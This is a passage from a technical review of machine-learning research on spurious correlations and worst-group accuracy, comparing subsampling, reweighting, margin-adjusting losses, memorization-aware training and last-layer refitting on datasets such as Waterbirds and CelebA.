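In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Fazla and Hashemi similarly found that training on a random 10% of Waterbirds led to worst-group accuracy about 30 points lower than training on a group-balanced 10%.

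The main subject of Dharmasiri and colleagues is coreset selection, which looks for a small subset of the data that trains a model nearly as well as the whole. They tested five ways of scoring images and five rules for choosing among them, on ten datasets with known spurious correlations. They measured a subset's bias by how much more often a spurious attribute occurs with a label than it does overall:

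$$\text{bias level}=\max_{y,a}\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a)}$$

Choosing difficult images could lower this figure, because minority images are often difficult, but a lower bias level did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. One possible reason, based on the 2020 argument, is that a subset of difficult images may also contain many half-hidden birds, which make the core feature harder to use even when the groups are closer to balance. Random subsampling within groups does not favor such images.

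### The results with under 5% of the data

Sagawa and colleagues subsampled CelebA to 1,387 images per group (3.4% of the data) and Waterbirds to 56 (4.6%). On these sets, and on a subsampled version of their artificial data, larger models had lower average and worst-group error.

| Training on CelebA | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
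| Large network, subsampled data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The large network was trained on about one image in thirty, yet its worst-group error was 10 points lower and its average error was about the same. On Waterbirds, a large model trained on subsampled data performed at least comparably to the best small reweighted model.

Both rows have a much higher average error than ordinary training, whose best average error on CelebA was 4.6%. Sagawa and colleagues observed that using a large model and using all the data both help lower average error, but low worst-group error seemed possible only without combining them.

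### Stopping before the limit

The theory describes the limit of infinite training time, which no actual training run reaches. If the effect of the example weights fades slowly, a network whose training is stopped early enough should still benefit from them.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this with large pretrained networks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings, ran each five times, and chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. They reweighted by drawing rare examples more often, which on average is equivalent to giving the loss on those examples more weight. CivilComments, in the last row, is a dataset of online comments to classify as toxic or not. Its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as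 a religion.

| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Reweighting | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

When tuned this way, reweighting works about as well as subsampling. Even ERM reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60% in the 2019 experiments, so much of the apparent benefit of balancing can come from careful model selection.

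The objection is therefore sound as practical advice, but the settings behind these results support the theory. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted runs stopped after 3 of 360 possible epochs and used the strongest penalty on large weights that Idrissi and colleagues tried. The best subsampled runs lasted about 175 epochs, though each had only 224 images. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy on average and subsampling lost 1.5. Reweighting works in a large network as long as something keeps the network from fitting all the training data, whereas the 2020 argument assumes that the network fits all of it.

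Sagawa and colleagues saw the same dependence in their own models. A stronger penalty lowered worst-group error but raised average error in the large reweighted models, and it made little difference in the small ones.

Choosing when to stop training also requires group labels on the held-out data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, reweighting lost 17.2 points and subsampling lost 10.4.

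They also suggest that reweighting with early stopping is effectively subsampling. A sampler that draws equally from every group soon repeats the minority examples, and if training stops early, it will have missed much of the majority. They write that the best reweighted network on CelebA stopped after 3 epochs and had seen only 44% of the majority examples.

That figure looks too low. One epoch draws about 40,700 images from each CelebA group, which would cover about 44% of the non-blond images, and three epochs would cover about 83%. Their list of the best settings gives 6.2 epochs for this network, which would cover nearly all of them. On Waterbirds, three epochs would cover about 64% of the landbirds on land, whereas subsampling keeps 1.6%. Missing majority images can therefore account for only a small part of the success of early stopping. A simpler explanation is that training stopped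 before the weights lost their effect.

Subsampling can perform worse than methods that use all the data. On MultiNLI, it keeps about 9,100 of 206,175 sentence pairs and reached 68.9%, while group DRO, which uses all of them, reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues attribute this gap to the spurious correlation being mild. Few pairs contain a negation word, so breaking the correlation helps little, and the discarded data would have been useful.

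### Whether the tails of the data explain it

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit of discarding data without relying on memorization. The max-margin boundary depends only on the points nearest to it, which are the extreme points of each group, and a larger group's extreme points tend to lie farther from its mean. The largest of 56 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 3,498 draws, the number of landbirds on land, is typically about 3.6 above it.

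Picture the majority and minority points of one label as two round clouds whose centres are some distance apart along the spurious feature. If the majority cloud is large enough to cover the minority cloud, no minority point touches the boundary, and the classifier is the one that training on the majority alone would give. Up to small terms, the condition in their theorem is

$$X_{\max}(p)-X_{\max}(m)\ \ge\ 2\|\psi\|$$

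where X_max(p) and X_max(m) are the typical extremes of groups of size p and m, and ‖ψ‖ is half the distance between the centres. Subsampling makes the clouds the same size, which restores the symmetry and removes the spurious feature from the classifier.

None of this happens with uniformly distributed data, which have a hard edge. Between −1 and 1, the largest of 56 draws is already about 0.96, so thousands more draws hardly extend the cloud. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM then tends towards the classifier that uses only the core feature, and discarding data gains nothing. (Their abstract attributes the effect to "heavy tails", but the theorems cover distributions such as the normal, whose tails the paper itself classes as light.)

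This theory describes a milder failure than the one in the 2020 experiments. With normal noise and groups of 3,498 and 56, the left side of the condition is about 1.3, so the spurious feature's mean could be at most about 0.65 standard deviations from zero. That makes the feature too noisy for the 2020 argument, which depends on a clean one. The theory also assumes that a linear classifier can separate the training data, which in two dimensions requires a very clean core feature. With such a feature, even the ERM classifier would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand new minority points.

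Chaudhuri and colleagues extended the theorems to more dimensions and tested the idea on photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, reduced its 2,048 final features to the four combinations that carry about 99% of their variance, and trained a linear classifier on those four numbers. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large as with all 2,048 features.

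A linear classifier on four features can memorize almost nothing, so discarding data can help even without memorization. But the comparison was with ERM, which has poor worst-group error in small models too. Reweighting might have done as well on four features, but they did not report trying it. They also showed that the main feature in Waterbirds does not look uniformly distributed, and concluded only that tails "might contribute" to the success of subsampling.

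### Losses that set a margin for each group

If weights fail because they don't affect the margins in the limit, one remedy is a loss that does. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed the vector-scaling loss (VS-loss), which has three adjustable numbers for each group g:

$$\ell(y,g,f(x))=\omega_g\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_g}\,e^{-\Delta_g\,y f(x)}\big)$$

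Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι shifts the margin and Δ multiplies it. For a large margin m, the loss is close to ω·e^ι·e^(−Δm). The shift therefore does the same job as a weight, and it fades in the same way. The factor Δ doesn't fade, because it grows in importance along with the margin. Kini and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained on this loss tends towards the smallest weights that satisfy

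$$\Delta_{g_i}\,y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ \ge\ 1\quad\text{for every } i$$

A group with a small Δ must therefore have a large margin. In the three-image example, setting Δ to 1 for the majority and 1/4 for the minority requires margins of at least 1 and 4, respectively. The solution has a core weight of 2 and a spurious weight of zero, with all three images still in the training set. The new minority image with the half-hidden bird is now classified correctly. A Δ smaller than 1/4 for the minority would give the spurious feature a negative weight.

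The factor Δ does some harm at the start of training because it weakens the minority's influence on the classifier. When all outputs are zero, a Δ of 1/4 has the same effect on the first step as a weight of 1/4. Kini and colleagues compensate with the shift ι, which helps early in training even though its effect fades later.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed the loss on data much like the 2020 simulations. They set each group's Δ roughly equal to its share of the training set, with matching values for ω and ι, and proved that

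$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}\ \le\ Q\!\left(\frac{c\,(\|\mu_c\|^2+\|\mu_s\|^2)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where μ_c and μ_s are the average core and spurious signals for a positive label and attribute, d is the number of input features, c is a constant, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If the signals grow fast enough with d, worst-group error goes to zero. With weights and shifts alone, it can stay above a fixed level however large d becomes. The classifier fits every training point in both cases, so fitting everything does not by itself condemn the minority. Behnia and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with 200 training points, though they computed the limiting classifiers directly instead of training to reach them.

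The bound cannot strictly hold for every degree of imbalance, although it is supposed to. In one of the paper's illustrations, the number of minority training examples falls below one as d grows, and no loss can adjust the margin of a group that has no examples.

The proof's other conditions are also far from those of the image experiments. The proof requires d to be larger than a multiple of n² log n, and n² alone is 23 million for a training set the size of Waterbirds. It also assumes that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. Both features have the same noise in this model, so this assumption excludes every case where the spurious signal is clearer, which is the case that worried Sagawa and colleagues. The two papers overlap only where the signals are equally clear, and in that setting large reweighted models had already begun to do worse than small ones.

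## Which assumptions of the argument can be dropped

The 2020 argument assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, that the learning rule picks the smallest weights, and that the model is large enough to fit every example. Later papers relax each of these assumptions, but they usually add others.

### A core feature that never misleads

In the 2020 theorem, the core feature indicates the wrong label for at least 16% of examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorize many examples. Sagawa and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a model might also fail to learn to use an accurate core feature if doing so requires a more complex function or larger weights.

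The earlier example with three images has this property. The core feature has the right sign in all three, with values of 0.5, 2 and 2, so a core weight of 2 gives every image a margin of at least 1 without using the background. That separator has a squared norm of 4, while the minimum-norm separator, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, has a squared norm of only 1. The minimum-norm separator uses the background, although there is nothing to memorize, because the core feature alone would need a weight of 2 to give the half-hidden bird a margin of 1.

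Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that this happens more widely. They observe, on CIFAR10 among other data, that the norm of the max-margin classifier grows with the number of training points, and they assume this growth in their argument. Fitting only the few minority points with the core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set that way. In the three-image example, the minority image needs a core weight of only 0.5, while all three together need 2. They call this difference in norms a geometric skew. Because of it, a classifier can use the background to fit most of the majority and add just enough core weight to fit the minority. They prove that the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature in tasks of this kind, even though the core features alone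 could fit the whole training set.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reach a similar result for a linear task in which the core feature determines the label and the spurious feature does not. They prove that ordinary training with gradient descent and the logistic loss produces a classifier that depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature. They attribute this to the training's bias toward large margins, and show that in the same setting, classifiers with uniform margins depend only on the core feature.

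To see why uniform margins help, suppose the core feature is exactly 1 or −1, matching the label. A core weight of 1 then gives every example a margin of exactly 1. Adding weight to the background raises the majority margins and lowers the minority ones, so requiring equal margins keeps the background weight at zero. The logistic loss does not require this. Uniform margins would not prevent reliance on the background in a model with enough noise features, because the model could equalize the margins by memorizing examples. Puli and colleagues' result accordingly concerns a setting without overparameterization.

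### Turning memorization on and off

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) keeps the noise features of the 2020 model but makes the core feature fully predictive. Each of the d noise features has variance σ_ε². A factor γ scales up the spurious feature so that the model learns it faster. The attribute agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training examples and in half of the test examples.

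Their illustration uses ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5. In both runs, the model first learns the spurious feature and gets the majority right. Without noise features, it then has to shift its weight to the core feature to fit the minority, and it ends up accurate on new majority and minority examples. With noise features, it memorizes the minority examples instead, so the training loss reaches zero but the model fails on new minority examples.

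This experiment is close to the test missing from the studies of memorization in trained networks, because it prevents memorization during training without changing the rest of the task. In the run where the model could not memorize, learning the spurious feature first did no lasting harm. However, the model is linear and the data are artificial.

Theorem 2.2 in the paper makes the contrast formal for a linear classifier trained with ERM and a vanishing penalty on large weights, as the number of examples n goes to infinity. The classifier fits every training example in both cases:

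- If the noise features vanish (σ_ε → 0), it relies only on the core feature, and its accuracy on new examples tends to 100%.
- If σ_ε stays above zero, d is much larger than log n, and γ is much larger than σ_ε√(d/m), where m is the number of majority examples, it predicts the attribute a for new examples, whatever their label.

The proof simplifies the model by treating the core and spurious features as noise-free.

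The condition on d cannot be sufficient. If d is far smaller than n, a linear classifier has too few weights for its training accuracy to differ much from its accuracy on new examples from the same distribution. Yet the theorem implies that the classifier fits every training example and misclassifies all new minority examples. The proof seems to go wrong in bounding the overlap between noise vectors, where a factor of 1/λ turns into λ (λ is the strength of the vanishing penalty). The effect is real, but it requires many more noise features than the theorem states.

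The norm calculation from the 2020 model shows roughly what it takes. Suppose 2,700 majority and 300 minority examples have a core feature of ±1 and a spurious feature of ±5, with no noise in either, and let L be the squared length of each noise vector. Using the core feature alone costs a squared norm of 1 and requires no memorization. Using the spurious feature alone needs a weight of only 0.2, but it leaves each minority example 2 short of the required margin, so the cost is

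$$0.2^2+\frac{300\times 2^2}{L}=0.04+\frac{1{,}200}{L}$$

This is below 1 once L exceeds 1,250. If the classifier is allowed to mix the two features, it starts to misclassify new minority examples at an L of about 1,420.

With noise vectors of length 1, as in the earlier worked example, the model would therefore strongly favor a perfect core feature. If the spurious feature were no larger than the core feature, the model would favor the core feature at any L. The argument can thus drop the assumption that the core feature is noisier, but only if the spurious feature is larger in scale and the minority examples are easy to memorize.

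### Memorization-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turn this diagnosis into a training method, memorization-aware training (MAT). A model cannot have memorized an image it has not trained on, so a wrong prediction suggests that the usual cues are misleading for that image. To get predictions for every training image from a model that has not seen it, they use an existing method that trains two helper networks on random halves of the data and encourages each to learn the easy, biased rule. Each helper then predicts the labels for the other half.

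MAT converts these predictions into label probabilities p̄, corrected for how often each prediction turns out to be right, and adds their logarithms to the main network's outputs during training:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MAT}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i)+\log\bar p(\cdot\mid x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f(x) gives one output per label, and softmax turns the outputs into probabilities.

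If a helper classifies Waterbirds purely by background, it predicts "landbird" for all 3,554 training images on land, of which 56 show waterbirds. MAT subtracts log(3,498/56), or about 4.1, from the margin that enters the loss for each of those 56, and adds the same amount for each landbird on land. Relying on the background therefore reduces the loss very little, so training strongly favors features that distinguish the 56 exceptions. Training requires no group labels.

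Bayat and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. Group DRO used group labels in training. In the last column, MAT used no true group labels, even to choose settings and the stopping point.

| | ERM | Group DRO | MAT | MAT, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
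| CelebA | 47.2% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 73.8% | 74.0% | 68.1% |

Much of MAT's 43-point gain on CelebA is due to a weak baseline. MAT would lead the better-tuned ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues by only about 11 points on CelebA and 3 on Waterbirds. It also lowered average accuracy, from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA and from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds. Still, MAT matches or beats group DRO without group labels in training, which is a strong result.

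The MAT result is weaker evidence that memorization caused the original failure. MAT evened out estimated memorization scores between the groups on Waterbirds, but it also gives minority images far more influence on training, which can help for reasons unrelated to memorization.

MAT may also have the same limit as reweighting. Bayat and colleagues show in a small simulation that shifting the outputs can change the classifier that training approaches, while reweighting cannot. But the shift in that simulation grows in proportion to the model's weights. MAT's shift is fixed, so its effect fades in the same way as that of a weight on the loss. A linear model trained forever with MAT would end at the max-margin classifier, though in practice MAT stops training early.

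### Any classifier with a large enough margin

So far the harm has come from one particular separator, the one with the smallest weights. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, ask whether a different rule for choosing among separators could avoid it. In their model the training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, which differ only in a number θ:

$$x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big)$$

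The vector μ_c is the core signal, and the orthogonal vector μ_s is the spurious signal. The spurious signal always points towards the correct label at θ = 1, is absent at θ = 0, and always points towards the wrong label at θ = −1. The majority groups discussed so far have θ = 1, and the minority groups have θ = −1.

The robust error of a classifier is its highest error over all θ between −1 and 1. It reaches 1/2 once the classifier responds to the spurious signal as strongly as to the core signal, because the two cancel at θ = −1.

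Wald and colleagues measure how comfortably a classifier w fits the training data by its normalized margin, which is at least γ if every training example satisfies

$$\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\|w\|}>\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$$

where d is the number of input features. (This γ is unrelated to the scaling factor of Bayat and colleagues.) Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of training examples from the two environments, each above 65, and N their total. The theorem fixes θ₁ = 1, a margin γ of at most 1/(4√N), and a θ₂ that is not too far below zero. For every such choice there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > N for which all of the following hold, each with probability at least 99%:

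- A two-stage rule finds a classifier with robust error as close to zero as desired.
- Simply averaging the training examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that separates the data with a normalized margin above 1/(4√N).
- Every learning rule whose classifier separates the data with normalized margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

### Why fitting every example brings in the spurious signal

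The proof first shows that only combinations of the training examples matter. The directions of μ_c and μ_s are random, so the learner knows nothing about them beyond what the data reveal. Any part of w at right angles to all the training examples is then a blind guess in a space of very many dimensions, and it is almost certainly nearly at right angles to both signals too. What remains has the form

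$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

The coefficients β_i play the same role as the memorization coefficients in the 2020 theorem. In high dimensions, with weak signals, an example's margin comes mostly from its own noise vector. If the noise vectors and w are scaled to length 1, the margin on example i is roughly β_i. A margin of γ on every example therefore requires every coefficient to be at least about γ.

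But an example from the first environment cannot contribute its noise vector alone. It also brings its core and spurious signals into w. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the coefficients in the two environments, and r_c and r_s the lengths of the two signals, then

$$\frac{\text{response to the spurious signal}}{\text{response to the core signal}}\approx\frac{r_s^2\,(S_1+\theta_2 S_2)}{r_c^2\,(S_1+S_2)}$$

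Suppose there are 800 examples with θ = 1 and 100 with θ = 0, and the spurious signal is twice as long as the core signal, so that r_s² = 4r_c². The ratio falls below 1 only if S₂ is more than three times S₁. If the 800 examples have the minimum coefficient γ, the coefficients of the other 100 must average more than 24γ. The squared coefficients add to about 1, so γ can be at most about 0.004. Equal coefficients would allow a margin of 0.033. Any classifier with a normalized margin above 0.004 therefore has a robust error of at least 1/2 here, whether or not its weights are the smallest possible.

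The same arithmetic shows that the theorem does not rule out every perfect fit on a given dataset, since a classifier with a margin below 0.004 could still be robust here. Wald and colleagues exclude smaller margins by choosing a dataset with a stronger spurious signal, so the bad dataset depends on γ. They also note that the ideal classifier, w = μ_c, separates the training data when the target robust error is small enough. However, no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from other separators with a similar or larger margin.

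The VS-loss of Kini and colleagues is designed to give the smaller environment much larger margins. Behnia and colleagues prove that it can bring worst-group error to zero. This doesn't contradict Wald and colleagues' theorem, because Behnia and colleagues assume a core signal at least as strong as the spurious one, while the theorem's proof requires a stronger spurious signal.

### Where the theorem applies

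The noise in this model is the same in every direction, so the spurious feature's advantage again comes from its strength. The theorem holds even for environments of equal size, if θ₂ is close to 0 and the core signal is weak enough.

The result is much more limited for minority groups in which the spurious feature points the wrong way, because it requires θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288N₂). With 800 and 100 examples and the largest γ allowed, θ₂ has to be above about −0.04, so the feature can point only very slightly the wrong way in the second environment. For θ₂ = −1, the condition requires more than 4,600 examples from the first environment for each one from the second, and over 300,000 in total. This is unlikely to be a real threshold, as with the ratio of 2,000 to 1 in the 2020 theorem, but Waterbirds is far from meeting it.

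### A two-stage rule that does not fit everything

The rule that succeeds splits the data from each environment in half. It uses the first halves to compute one classifier per environment, w₁ and w₂, each the average of that environment's examples multiplied by their labels. It then uses the second halves to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, so that the combined classifier v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ gives positive examples the same average output in both environments, a fairness condition known as equal opportunity.

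Apart from noise, w₁ contains μ_c + θ₁μ_s and w₂ contains μ_c + θ₂μ_s. The fairness condition forces v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ to be close to zero, which cancels the spurious signal. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, the two classifiers get equal weight. If θ₂ = 0, the rule drops the first classifier and keeps only the one from the environment without the correlation, much as subsampling discards majority data. This works only if the environments differ, and the simplified statement of the result requires θ₁ and θ₂ to be more than 0.1 apart.

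The second stage has only two numbers to adjust, so it cannot memorize anything. It can therefore enforce a condition that a large model would satisfy only on the training examples.

Wald and colleagues checked this in simulations with 800 and 100 examples, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. They compared ERM with group DRO and four other methods meant to remove reliance on spurious features. All five improved on ERM when d was small. Once d exceeded roughly 100 features, the classifiers fitted all the training data, and their robust accuracy fell back towards that of ERM. The two-stage rule stayed robust as d grew.

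Their test on Waterbirds used the 2020 set-up of random features on a frozen ResNet-18. They measured how much the share of waterbirds that the model labelled as landbirds differed between the two backgrounds. Penalizing this gap reduced it in smaller models but stopped working at about 1,000 random features, where the model began to fit every training image. Once the model fits the training set perfectly, the penalty has little left to correct, as with reweighting.

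In the two-stage version, the penalty narrowed the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. This modest gain would shrink the ERM model's gap in the 2020 talk from 35 points to 28. A smaller gap also does not guarantee a lower worst-group error, since a model can narrow the gap by doing worse on water.

### Large models that cannot fit everything

If perfect fit is the problem, a large model that doesn't fit its training data perfectly should do better. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the squared size of the weights to the training loss. They raised λ to 0.1 on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data, from 0.0001 in the main CelebA experiment and essentially zero in the other two. With the stronger penalty, even the largest models no longer reached zero training error.

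The penalty's effect depended on the objective. Large reweighted models had much lower worst-group error with the penalty than without it on all three datasets. Subsampled models did well with or without it. ERM models did as badly with it as without it, or worse.

For reweighted models, however, the penalty did not always reverse the trend with size. At λ = 0.1, the best reweighted model on CelebA and on the artificial data was still a small one, while on Waterbirds larger models did better within the range tested. At λ = 10, larger models did better on both Waterbirds and the artificial data. Sagawa and colleagues did not try a range of penalties on CelebA because each would have needed its own learning rate.

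The results may be mixed partly because the same λ restrains a large model less. If every feature in a random-feature model is duplicated and every coefficient halved, the model's output is unchanged, but the sum of its squared coefficients, and therefore its penalty, is halved. With λ fixed, a model with more features can therefore fit more of the training set for the same penalty. Sagawa and colleagues found that as models grew, worst-group error levelled off at different values for different penalties, but they warned that the curves might still meet at larger sizes.

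Whether a perfect fit does harm can also depend on the size of the noise features. The 2024 preprint of *The Pitfalls of Memorization* gives an example without any spurious feature, in which a model trained on noisy labels predicts a number from one core feature and a set of noise features. When the noise features were small, the model learned the true relationship and used them only to fit the errors in the labels. When they were ten times as large, it learned the relationship only partly and memorized the rest. Training loss was practically zero in both cases. As in the calculation for a perfect core feature, the outcome depended on how easy it was to memorize.

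### Regression, where a penalty can increase reliance

Bombari and Mondelli find the opposite effect of an L2 penalty. They study ridge regression, which predicts a number by minimizing the average squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. The label depends only on the core feature, plus some noise in the label itself, and the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. They measure reliance by pairing the spurious feature with a core feature drawn independently and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

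$$\mathcal C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_{\mathrm{core}},x_{\mathrm{spu}}),\,y\big)$$

If the model ignores the spurious feature, this is zero.

Without a penalty, and with more training examples than input numbers, reliance is zero on average. As λ rises, reliance grows from zero to a peak and then declines. A case with one core and one spurious number, each with variance 1, and unlimited data shows how this comes about. If their correlation is α, the weights are

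$$w_{\mathrm{core}}=\frac{1+\lambda-\alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}\qquad w_{\mathrm{spu}}=\frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}$$

The table uses α = 0.8, which is the correlation between label and attribute at a majority fraction of 0.9.

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Reliance 𝒞 | Spurious ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
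| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

Squaring penalizes one large weight more than two moderate ones, so the penalty spreads the prediction over both correlated features. Reliance eventually falls only because the whole output shrinks. The ratio in the last column keeps rising, and this ratio is what matters for a classifier, which uses only the sign of the output.

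This case involves no memorization or perfect fit, and the core feature is not noisier than the spurious one. Reliance on the spurious feature again depends on its strength as well as on the correlation. When Bombari and Mondelli changed the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks so that a few strong patterns dominated them less, reliance on the background fell.

They also show how model size enters. A random-feature model with p features, far more than the n training examples, makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with an effective penalty of

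$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

The input has 2d numbers, and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function that the model applies to each random feature. At a fixed λ above zero, adding features lowers the effective penalty towards a floor set by the first term. A larger model therefore relies less on the spurious feature when the effective penalty is below the value at which reliance peaks, but lowering the penalty increases 𝒞 when it is above that value.

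The floor is above zero, so even an unpenalized random-feature model can rely on the spurious feature where unpenalized linear regression would not. The amount of reliance depends on the function applied to the features. In an experiment with 2,000 examples and d = 400, tanh gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. When λ is zero, adding more features makes no difference once p is large enough for the theorem to apply.

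The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because the penalty helped in the 2020 experiments when the data were reweighted. In the reweighted data, the spurious attribute is uncorrelated with the label. Setting α to zero in the formulas above makes the spurious weight zero for every λ, so a penalty cannot push a model towards the spurious feature in this way and can only limit memorization, which helps. Under ERM the correlation remains, and a strong penalty in the 2020 experiments left worst-group error as high as before or raised it, which is consistent with the regression theory.

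The core feature also differs between the two settings. In the regression model, it gives the best possible prediction, and an unpenalized linear model learns to use it. In the 2020 simulations, it is noisy, and the spurious feature improves average accuracy even without a penalty. Reducing the effective penalty therefore moves the regression model towards the core feature, but makes it easier for a reweighted classifier to memorize.

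## Whether large models lack the core feature or fail to use it

In a linear model the core feature is part of the input, so the classifier can go wrong only in how much weight it gives that feature. A deep network has to build its features from pixels. If it memorizes waterbirds on land "instead of learning the core feature", it may never have built a feature for the bird, or it may have built one that its final layer gives too little weight. In the second case, changing the final layer would be enough to fix the model.

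### Refitting the last layer

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer:

$$f(x)=w\cdot e(x)+b$$

Here e(x) is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image (2,048 in a ResNet-50), and w and b are the last layer's parameters. To tell the two cases apart, researchers freeze e, discard w and b, and fit new values on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. They then measure worst-group accuracy on new images. The background doesn't predict the label in balanced data, so using it doesn't help the new layer.

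Suppose e(x) contains only a bird score and a background score, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land then gets an output of 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. Refitting the weights on balanced data would move the background weight to about zero and correct the error. If e(x) had no bird score, no choice of weights could bring worst-group accuracy above 50%.

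Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, used this approach to answer the 2020 paper. They trained overparameterized models with ERM, froze the features and refitted only the classifier, for example after subsampling the dominant groups. They also tried a correction that leaves every weight alone and changes only the threshold for a positive prediction:

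$$\text{predict the positive label if } f(x)>t_{a(x)}$$

Each value of the spurious attribute a has its own threshold, chosen on held-out data. The idea came from the models' outputs, which were shifted by a consistent amount between groups. In the example above, a water background adds 2 to the output and a land background subtracts 2, so thresholds of 2 for water and −2 for land classify all four groups correctly. Unlike a refit, this correction requires knowing the background of every new image.

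Menon and colleagues found both corrections competitive with methods that change the training. They also claim that larger models can have lower worst-group error after correction, but only in "certain settings".

### How much a refit recovers

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the refit more widely in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, calling it deep feature reweighting. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with ERM, then refitted the last layer on a group-balanced subset of the held-out data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

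| | ERM | ERM, last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The refit roughly matches group DRO on three datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. However, it lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the new layer stops using a cue that usually predicts the correct label.

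In another experiment, without the refit, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds with no minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the same grey images. The first network could therefore recognize the birds about as well as the second, but on ordinary images the backgrounds outweighed the birds in its predictions.

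In the same networks, the output for a whole photograph was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This also explains why shifting the threshold can work. If the background mostly adds a constant, subtracting that constant leaves roughly the output for the bird alone.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether training methods designed to protect the worst group produce better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. Refitting the last layer of both models changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method they tried improved on ERM by more than 1 or 2 points when both had been refitted this way.

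The comparison included reweighted networks. On several datasets, their worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, but stopping early made little difference once the last layer was refit. So when the benefit of reweighting fades late in training, much of the decline probably comes from the last layer, with the core feature still available in the layers below.

### Features that were there before training

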